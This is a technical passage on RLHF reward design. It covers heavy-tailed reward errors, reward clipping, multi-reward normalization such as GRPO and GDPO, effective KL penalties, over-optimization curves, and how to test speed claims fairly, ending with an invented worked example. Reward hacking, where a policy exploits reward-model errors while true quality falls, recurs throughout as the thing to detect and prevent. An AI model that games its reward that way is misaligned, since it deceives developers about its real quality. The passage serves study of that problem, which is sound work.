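*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a theoretical reason to limit rewards from above. It splits the score into true quality plus an error and shows that whether a KL penalty can keep the policy from exploiting the error depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, and no optimal policy exists.

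The proof constructs a policy that gives answers scoring above some threshold t more often and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, the new policy raises that probability to 1/t.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t, reference policy | Share, new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
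|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 1.5 | 0.000027 |

The rise in score stays the same while the KL divergence falls towards zero. A still larger threshold, with ten times the share of answers above it, would raise the score by 15, again with almost no KL divergence. Since almost all answers are unchanged, true quality stays about the same if it is not also heavy-tailed. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the score by 1.5 would require a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

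A sigmoid or quantile reward blocks this strategy, because an answer given 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. A log-sigmoid also blocks it, since its upper limit is 0. The function has to act on each answer's score before averaging. If the sigmoid acts on the average score instead, the policy can still push the average to the flat part of the curve with a few extreme answers, and it then gains most by reducing its KL divergence to zero.

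The paper's measurements suggest that current reward models rarely have this problem. The researchers studied two open reward models. Scores looked approximately normal for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on random text and for the 7-billion-parameter model on answers by Llama 2, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 1.9 points above the average answer. Giving it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 but add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, because the sequence was so improbable. They could not search all sequences, so rarer extremes may exist.

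Light tails don't rule out reward hacking either. The paper proves that lowering β raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that quality falls when a policy optimizes a reward model too strongly. The paper suggests this is probably because errors and quality are related, for instance because text that the reward model overrates is often bad. Limiting the reward reduces how much the policy gains from such errors but doesn't remove them. A policy can still exploit a flaw that raises its answers' chance of winning from 50% to 90%.

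Limiting a reward can also distort it when its extreme values are real. A share-trading program needs to avoid rare huge losses, but clipping its profits and losses would teach it to ignore how large they are. Clipping has worked better for Atari games, where researchers commonly limit each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1.

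## Combining several rewards that have different scales

Many training programs score each answer several times, for example for helpfulness, safety and format, and add the scores with fixed weights. How strongly each score influences the policy depends on both its weight and how much it varies between answers. A score that barely varies hardly affects which answer gets the highest total, even if its weight is large.

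Suppose a helpfulness score has a spread of 2 and a safety score has a spread of 0.2. The developer gives each a weight of 1 and sets β to 1. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policy raises the average of each score by

w · s²/β points, or w · s/β spreads

where w is the weight and s the spread. Helpfulness rises by 4 points, or 2 spreads, so the average answer is more helpful than 98% of the reference policy's answers. Safety rises by 0.04 points, or 0.2 spreads, and the average answer is safer than only 58%. A score's pull on the policy is its weight times its spread, so here the pulls differ by a factor of 10. Raising the safety weight to 10 makes them equal. It also doubles the KL divergence at the optimum from 2 nats to 4, and β has to rise to 1.41 to undo that.

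If the scores conflict, the weaker one can get worse. With the original weights and a correlation of −0.3 between the scores, the average safety score changes by 0.04 − 0.3 · 0.2 · 2 = −0.08 points. In this example, the optimal policy scores lower on safety than the reference policy whenever the correlation is below −0.1.

A reward's standard deviation also changes during training. For a reward of 0 or 1, it is about 0.1 when 1% of answers score 1, 0.5 when half do, and about 0.1 again at 99%. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The correctness reward levelled off after about 30 steps, and its scores had almost stopped varying by then. The format reward began its rapid rise only at about that point, so most of the remaining signal came from format.

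### Summing first, then normalizing per prompt

With several rewards, GRPO usually adds them first and then normalizes the totals. This rescales every reward by the same factor, so the ratio of their influence in the example stays at 10 to 1.

The reward with the largest spread also largely determines the divisor, because the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances and covariances. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations. It leaves the weighted sum in the numerator unchanged, so it changes how much each prompt counts but not the rewards' relative weights within a prompt.

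*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to sum rewards before normalizing them. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each is scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (with a standard deviation that divides by G − 1). Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, so an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward.

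That loss comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation and would also occur with a single reward. *GDPO* and *BalCapRL* (2026) both describe a different loss, caused by summing, in which two answers that reach the same total in different ways get the same advantage. This is not a problem if the weights express what the developer wants, because answers with equal totals are then equally good and should get equal advantages. If one reward has a much larger scale by accident, the totals were already wrong before the normalization.

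### Normalizing each reward, then summing

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them. It then normalizes the totals over the whole batch. In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. In the helpfulness and safety example, both scores now count equally.

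Normalizing each reward separately can still erase differences between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all 0. They claim that GDPO's are not, but with equal weights GDPO's advantages are also 0, because the normalized values (0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41) cancel. GDPO is better understood as a reweighting of the rewards that changes from prompt to prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also describes it as implicit reward weighting, and warns that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

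Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, sampling four answers per prompt, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
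| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division, the model learned to make better calls but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific cause may be the difference in reward scales. On a prompt where all four answers are equally correct and only one has the right format, that answer's advantage is 0.75 without the division and 1.73 with it. On a prompt where two answers score −3 and two score 3 for correctness, the advantages are ±3 without the division and ±1 with it. The division makes the format signal about seven times stronger relative to the correctness signal. These figures are calculated from the reward ranges, not measured.

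The earlier section on per-prompt normalization favoured dividing learned scores by one number for all prompts. When several rewards are combined, each needs its own number, or the reward with the widest range will dominate the total.

Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. GDPO broke the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate than GRPO in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. This is weaker than the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. On the AIME competition problems, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training, probably because the models had exceeded 4,000 tokens on most of those problems.

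Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Later tests of GDPO

Two other teams found that separate normalization helps when one reward has a much larger scale. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained models without answer keys, using one reward for how many sampled answers agreed and another for the model's confidence in its own tokens. When the rewards were summed before normalizing, the gradient from the confidence reward was roughly ten times larger and accuracy fell. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a learned preference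 score and a 0/1 checklist. GDPO raised both rewards, while training on either one alone lowered the other.

On tasks with less extreme differences, the results are mixed:

- He and colleagues repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO beat GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but trailed it with the 3-billion-parameter one, 35.6% to 36.3%.
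- Hu, Jing and colleagues combined seven rewards for writing code. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. Their own method beat both at every size.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, lists four GDPO variants that failed or learned nothing. Some of them also ran out of memory or crashed, so the log is weak evidence against the method itself. Its advice is to make minor rewards conditional on correctness instead of normalizing them alongside it.

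GDPO's main weakness is that it gives every reward the same weight, even when the policy has almost nothing left to learn from it. In an example by He and colleagues, a nearly mastered reward differs by only ±0.05 between answers. GDPO's normalization enlarges these differences to ±1.41, close to the 1.73 from a reward the policy is still learning, and the wrong answer ends up ranked first. GRPO ranks the answers correctly here because the small differences stay small in the sum.

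He and colleagues address this by weighting each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, computed over the batch. Added to GDPO, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.6% to 36.6%. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies each weight by the share of the reward's range that the model has not yet earned. If format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.40, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.60. An answer with normalized rewards of 1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness then has an advantage of −0.23, compared with +1.0 under GDPO. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, mostly with one training run per setting. When a reward is far from its maximum because no answer could earn more, the method still gives it a large multiplier.

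### Summing log-sigmoid scores

A weighted sum lets a very good score on one property make up for a bad score on another. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid of the centered score, wanted a policy whose answers are good on every property at once. As with a single score, an answer is good on property i with probability σ(r_i − r_i,ref). If, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on different properties are independent, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Its logarithm is

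u(x,y) = Σ log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i,ref(x))

The sum of log-sigmoid scores therefore acts as a logical AND.

Their example compares a balanced answer, which has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, with a lopsided one, which has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The sum of the log-odds is 4.39 for both (log 9 + log 9 and log 0.82 + log 99), so training on the raw sum favours neither. The probability of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.446 for the lopsided one. If the reward is the log of this probability, the optimal policy raises the odds of the balanced answer against the lopsided one by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 0.1.

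The independence assumption matters little in this example. However the two properties depend on each other, the balanced answer is good on both with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and the lopsided one with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45, so the factor at β = 1 stays between 1.8 and 2.05. The assumption matters more when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. Adding the log-sigmoids of two identical helpfulness scores doubles the reward for helpfulness, which halves its effective β.

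Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the transformed scores, and set priorities with the reference scores instead. A lower reference score for one property makes its reward level off earlier, so training concentrates on the others.

They tested the sum with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores.

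One test used best-of-n selection, with n up to 191. Applying a log-sigmoid to a single reward can't change which response is selected, but applying it to each of several rewards before summing them can, so any difference had to come from how the scores were combined. The transformed sum won more often than the baseline. It also won more often with PPO, even at a low KL divergence, where the policy has had little opportunity for reward hacking. At a high KL divergence, the baseline's win rate fell and the gap became much larger.

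The selected answers also had more similar scores on the two properties, while the raw sum tended to produce answers that were strong on one and weak on the other. The win criterion requires both properties, so it suits a method designed to achieve both. A developer willing to trade some helpfulness for more harmlessness might prefer a weighted sum.

### What each procedure does to the KL penalty

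The table shows how much the reward part of the advantage grows under each procedure when an answer goes from average to one spread above average on one score. The helpfulness and safety scores are assumed to have spreads of 2 and 0.2 on every prompt, equal weights and no correlation. For the log-sigmoid row, the reference score equals the average, and the effective β holds for answers near it.

| Procedure | One spread more helpfulness | One spread more safety | Effective β, helpfulness | Effective β, safety |
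|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no division | 2.00 | 0.20 | β | β |
| Sum, then divide per prompt | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.01β | 2.01β |
| GDPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.83β | 0.28β |
| Divide each score by its spread under the reference policy, then sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2β | 0.2β |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | 0.57 | 0.10 | 2β | 2β |

GDPO gives each reward its own effective β on each prompt, and these values drift as each reward's spread changes. Dividing each reward by a spread measured once on the reference policy's answers prevents this drift.

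If an implementation sums the rewards and then divides the total by its standard deviation on each prompt, the effective β also depends on how the rewards are correlated. For two rewards that each have a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 1.95 if their correlation is 0.9 and 0.45 if it is −0.9. The KL penalty is then less than a quarter as strong, relative to the summed reward, on prompts where the rewards conflict as on prompts where they agree.

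The GDPO experiments provide little evidence about these effects because Liu and colleagues used KL coefficients of only 0.001 for tool calling and 0.0005 for mathematics. A developer who combines learned reward models with a stronger KL penalty would have to retune the coefficient β after switching to GDPO.

With log-sigmoid scores, the effective β for a property is β/(1 − P), where P is the probability that the answer is good on that property. For the lopsided answer, the effective β is 1.8β on the weak property and 100β on the strong one, so almost all the remaining incentive is to improve the weak property. In their PPO runs on both properties, Wang and colleagues used β from 0.014 to 0.106 with the transformed sum and from 0.073 to 0.195 with the best weighted sum of raw scores.

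## Testing whether a transformation made training faster

A transformation can change the units of the reward, the strength of the KL penalty and the size of the updates at once, and each of these changes can make a training curve steeper. A developer has to separate their effects to tell whether the policy really learns faster.

### Why a steeper curve proves nothing

Multiplying every score by 3 makes the curve of average reward rise three times as steeply for exactly the same policies. GRPO's centering makes the advantages in each group average 0, so a curve of average advantage stays flat however much the policy improves. Plotting the raw score avoids both problems.

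The raw score can still mislead if the transformation weakened the penalty. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, and at every moment the policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref · e^(θr), where θ starts at 0. The log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is then θr plus a constant, so the net reward is

r − βθr = (1 − βθ) · r, plus a constant

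The penalty cancels a fraction βθ of the reward. Suppose each update adds 0.01 · (1 − βθ) to θ, as would an exact natural gradient step, which measures its length by the change in the policy's probabilities. The average score is then θ points above its starting value, and the KL divergence is θ²/2 nats.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates needed to gain 4 points | 804 | 511 |
| KL at that point (nats) | 8 | 8 |
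| Gain after 2,000 updates | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| KL after 2,000 updates (nats) | 12 | 37 |

Halving β lets training reach the same policy in 36% fewer updates. If a transformation halved the effective β, a developer who counted updates to a given raw score would credit the transformation with a speedup that lowering β directly would also produce.

### Over-optimization curves

In the simplified calculation, β only affects how fast the policy moves along a fixed path and where it stops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found something similar in real training. To avoid paying for human judgements, they treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's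 scores.

They plotted both scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their curves peaked later and higher.

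All but one of these experiments used β = 0. In the exception, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold score depended only on the measured KL. They compared the penalty to early stopping because it made the policy settle earlier without changing the curve of gold score against KL. They added that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

At the same KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but showed no measurable gain in the gold score. This may be because the penalty makes the policy avoid changes that add divergence without raising the proxy score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalty must then produce a different policy, even if the gold score is the same.

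Gao and colleagues recentered and rescaled the scores only after training, which made the plots comparable without affecting the runs. They thought rescaling before training would have made little difference because Adam adjusts for gradient size. That is plausible at β = 0, but rescaling changes the effective β when β is positive.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL to compare optimization methods. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Matching KL therefore works best for comparing two transformations within one algorithm.

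### Later tests of the early-stopping reading

Several teams have reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) did so with open models and 25% of the training labels deliberately wrong. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with a different family of models. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found it in algorithms that sample new answers during training and in algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar trends for DPO and two related methods.

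The evidence that the KL penalty only acts as early stopping is more mixed. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed β = 0.2 to keep the gold score from falling, and the policy ended up clearly worse than it could have been, as it would if training had stopped too early. When they used the lowest score from five reward models instead, β = 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality.

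*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared training on general instructions with and without a penalty, and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. Without a penalty, its three models, from smallest to largest, had win rates 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points lower than with a tuned penalty. If the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, these gaps should have been close to zero, although stopping at a chosen KL would have tested this more directly.

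PPO's clipping may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues observed that clipping, which acts as an implicit penalty, seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. The 2026 experiments took one unclipped update per batch, so they lacked this possible protection. Lambert disagrees with Gao and colleagues' result, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL but may require more training steps.

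Other changes to training can move the curve of gold score against KL divergence. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the lowest possible value to tokens that a model of the reward model's training data classified as unsupported. The gold score kept rising at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall in runs that used an ordinary penalty with several values of β.

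The amount of preference data matters as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves, in a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, that the gain in gold score is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further divergence can't raise this limit. The paper's experiments with best-of-n and reweighted samples fitted the predicted dependence on M well, but they did not include reinforcement learning. If two runs use reward models trained on different amounts of data, their curves may therefore peak at different KL divergences.

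### The fair comparison

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes comparing algorithms at a fixed KL distance as common practice. For a claim about speed, the comparison needs a few more steps:

1. **Save the raw scores and the answers.** Another judge can then score the answers later.
2. **Sweep β separately for each reward.** Choose values that give overlapping ranges of KL. Very large values can be useless, since *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that β = 0.5 could make PPO collapse. Fu and colleagues' main comparison of the sigmoid with other rewards skipped this step.
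3. **Measure quality with an independent judge.** People or a much stronger model are the best choices. Lambert describes a cheaper option, which is to split the preference data in half and train a second reward model on the unused half, though the two models may share errors.
4. **Plot judged quality against measured KL for every checkpoint.** Use the same KL estimator throughout.
5. **Compare the curves, then count.** If they overlap, choose a point before the peak and count how many answers each run generated to reach it. If one curve is higher, the transformation also changed which policies training can reach, so report that separately from the speed.
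6. **Tune the learning rate of the baseline.** If a higher learning rate gives the untransformed run the same speed, the transformation only enlarged the updates.
7. **Repeat with several random seeds.** Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences.

The number of answers generated is a better measure of training speed than the number of updates, because generating text usually takes most of the time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an experiment in which generating a batch took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. A method that halves the number of updates but needs twice as many answers per update saves almost no time.

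*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training without a KL penalty can work at large scale. Such training has no β to sweep, but a developer can still compare checkpoints at equal KL and vary the learning rate.

Published plots do not always satisfy these conditions. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) sweeps β for every method, but plots its own method against a weighted mix of two KL terms, so the horizontal positions aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varies β for its method and for PPO and finds nearly identical curves of reward against KL on held-out prompts, with differences that seem to be mostly noise. Testing on held-out prompts can detect overfitting to the training prompts, but not reward hacking if the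 reward model used in training also does the scoring.

The choice of estimator matters because measured KL is noisy. The usual Monte Carlo estimate averages the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. A Rao-Blackwellized estimate reduces the noise by computing the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) found that using this estimate for the KL penalty during training also gave high rewards at a lower KL. Changing the estimator and the reward together would therefore make it hard to tell which one caused a difference between runs.

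### What to log

- **Raw score:** the average on a fixed set of prompts, so that changes in the prompt mix don't affect it.
- **Per-prompt spread:** computed from the raw scores and averaged over prompts.
- **Measured KL:** the divergence from the original reference policy over whole answers, in nats, even if training resets the reference.
- **Effective β:** for answers to one prompt, fit a straight line to the transformed scores against the raw ones and divide β by its slope. Include only transformations that act before the KL penalty enters.
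- **Gradient norm before clipping:** after clipping, the log would show the threshold whenever the gradient was too large.
- **Critic loss:** divide it by the square of the reward's scale before comparing runs.
- **Answer length:** the average and the share of answers that reach the limit.

A rising gradient norm can be an early sign of reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as judge. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began. Final accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 41.0% when training penalized large gradients.

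A rising norm does not prove that the policy is hacking the reward. In the same paper, the norm jumped after each reference reset, when the reward was improving quickly. The paper also warns that the norm would stay small if a policy settled in a flat region where the reward is wrong.

The raw score alone is no better as a warning signal. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds the proxy score near a chosen threshold, and the gold score kept changing.

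The table lists common symptoms, their likely causes and the run that would confirm each cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Run that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward rises faster, raw score does not | Different units | None; compute the raw scores of the saved answers |
| Raw score and KL both rise faster, quality at the same KL is unchanged | Lower effective β | Untransformed scores with β lowered to the same effective value |
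| Score rises faster from the first updates, before the penalty matters, and the gradient norm is larger | Larger updates | Untransformed scores with a higher learning rate |
| Raw score rises while judged quality falls | Reward hacking | Same transformation with a higher β; compare with earlier checkpoints |
| Raw score and KL barely change, gradient norm is small | Flat part of a nonlinear function, or a penalty that is too strong | Same function with its reference score moved closer to typical scores; then a lower β |
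| Critic loss jumps after a change of scale | Critic still predicts on the old scale | Same run with the critic's initial predictions rescaled |
| Answers become shorter or longer while the score hardly changes | Token-reward whitening, which can charge or pay for length | Same run without token-reward whitening |
| Effective β drifts while the configured β stays fixed | Division by the current batch's or group's spread | Same run with a divisor measured once on the reference policy |
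| Differences between seeds are as large as the claimed speedup | Noise | More seeds for both rewards |

Reward hacking and a lower effective β can have overlapping symptoms. Hu and colleagues' curves for GRPO and REINFORCE++, for example, could reflect either, and only a β sweep could distinguish them.

### An invented case, worked through

In this invented example, a team trains a policy with PPO at β = 0.1, using a reward model whose scores have a spread of 1. It then switches to a new reward model, trained longer on the same comparisons, whose scores have a spread of 3. The average score rises by 6 points over 400 updates with the new reward model, compared with 1.5 points with the old one. The team concludes that the policy is learning four times faster.

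The logs already make this doubtful. With the new reward model, the score rose by 2 spreads at a KL divergence of 16 nats. With the old one, it rose by 1.5 spreads at 9 nats. Both scores rose by half a spread per unit of √KL (2/4 and 1.5/3), which suggests that the policies are moving along similar curves and the new run has gone further. On the old scale, the new run's effective β is 0.033. Under the normal-distribution formula, its optimum is at 450 nats, compared with 50 for the old run, so it can keep drifting for much longer.

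The new reward model might still be better, because it may rank answers differently or space their scores in different proportions. The team calls this a difference in shape and runs two controls to separate it from the difference in scale. One triples the old scores to put the old shape at the new scale, and the other divides the new scores by 3 to put the new shape at the old scale. Both use β = 0.1, and the team rescales the critic's initial predictions to match. An independent judge then compares each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts with the reference policy's answers.

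| Run | Effective β on the old scale | KL after 400 updates | Win rate after 400 updates | Updates to reach 9 nats | Win rate at 9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 0.1 | 9 | 62% | 400 | 62% |
| New scores | 0.033 | 16 | 67% | 280 | 63% |
| Old scores, tripled | 0.033 | 16 | 66% | 290 | 61% |
| New scores, divided by 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 63% | 390 | 63% |

Tripling the old scores reproduces almost all of the speedup, and the new scores at the old scale train no faster than the old ones. At 9 nats, the four win rates are within 2 points of each other, and the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 2.2 points. The speedup therefore came from the scale, and the test showed no benefit from the new shape. If the new scores divided by 3 had reached 67% at 9 nats, that would have been evidence that the new reward model was better.

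The controls do not show whether the larger scale helped by weakening the penalty or by enlarging the updates. One more run, with the old scores and β = 0.033, would separate these effects. If it also reaches 9 nats in about 290 updates, the weaker penalty explains the speedup. If it takes closer to 400, the larger updates probably explain it, and the team should try a higher learning rate with the old scores.

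The team continues the two runs with the larger scale to 1,000 updates. Their win rates peak at about 70% near 25 nats and fall to 60% by 60 nats. The original setting, β = 0.1 for 400 updates, stopped before the peak, but leaving the new scores unscaled would eventually have taken the policy past it. The team divides the new scores by 3 and sweeps β to find a setting that stops near the peak.
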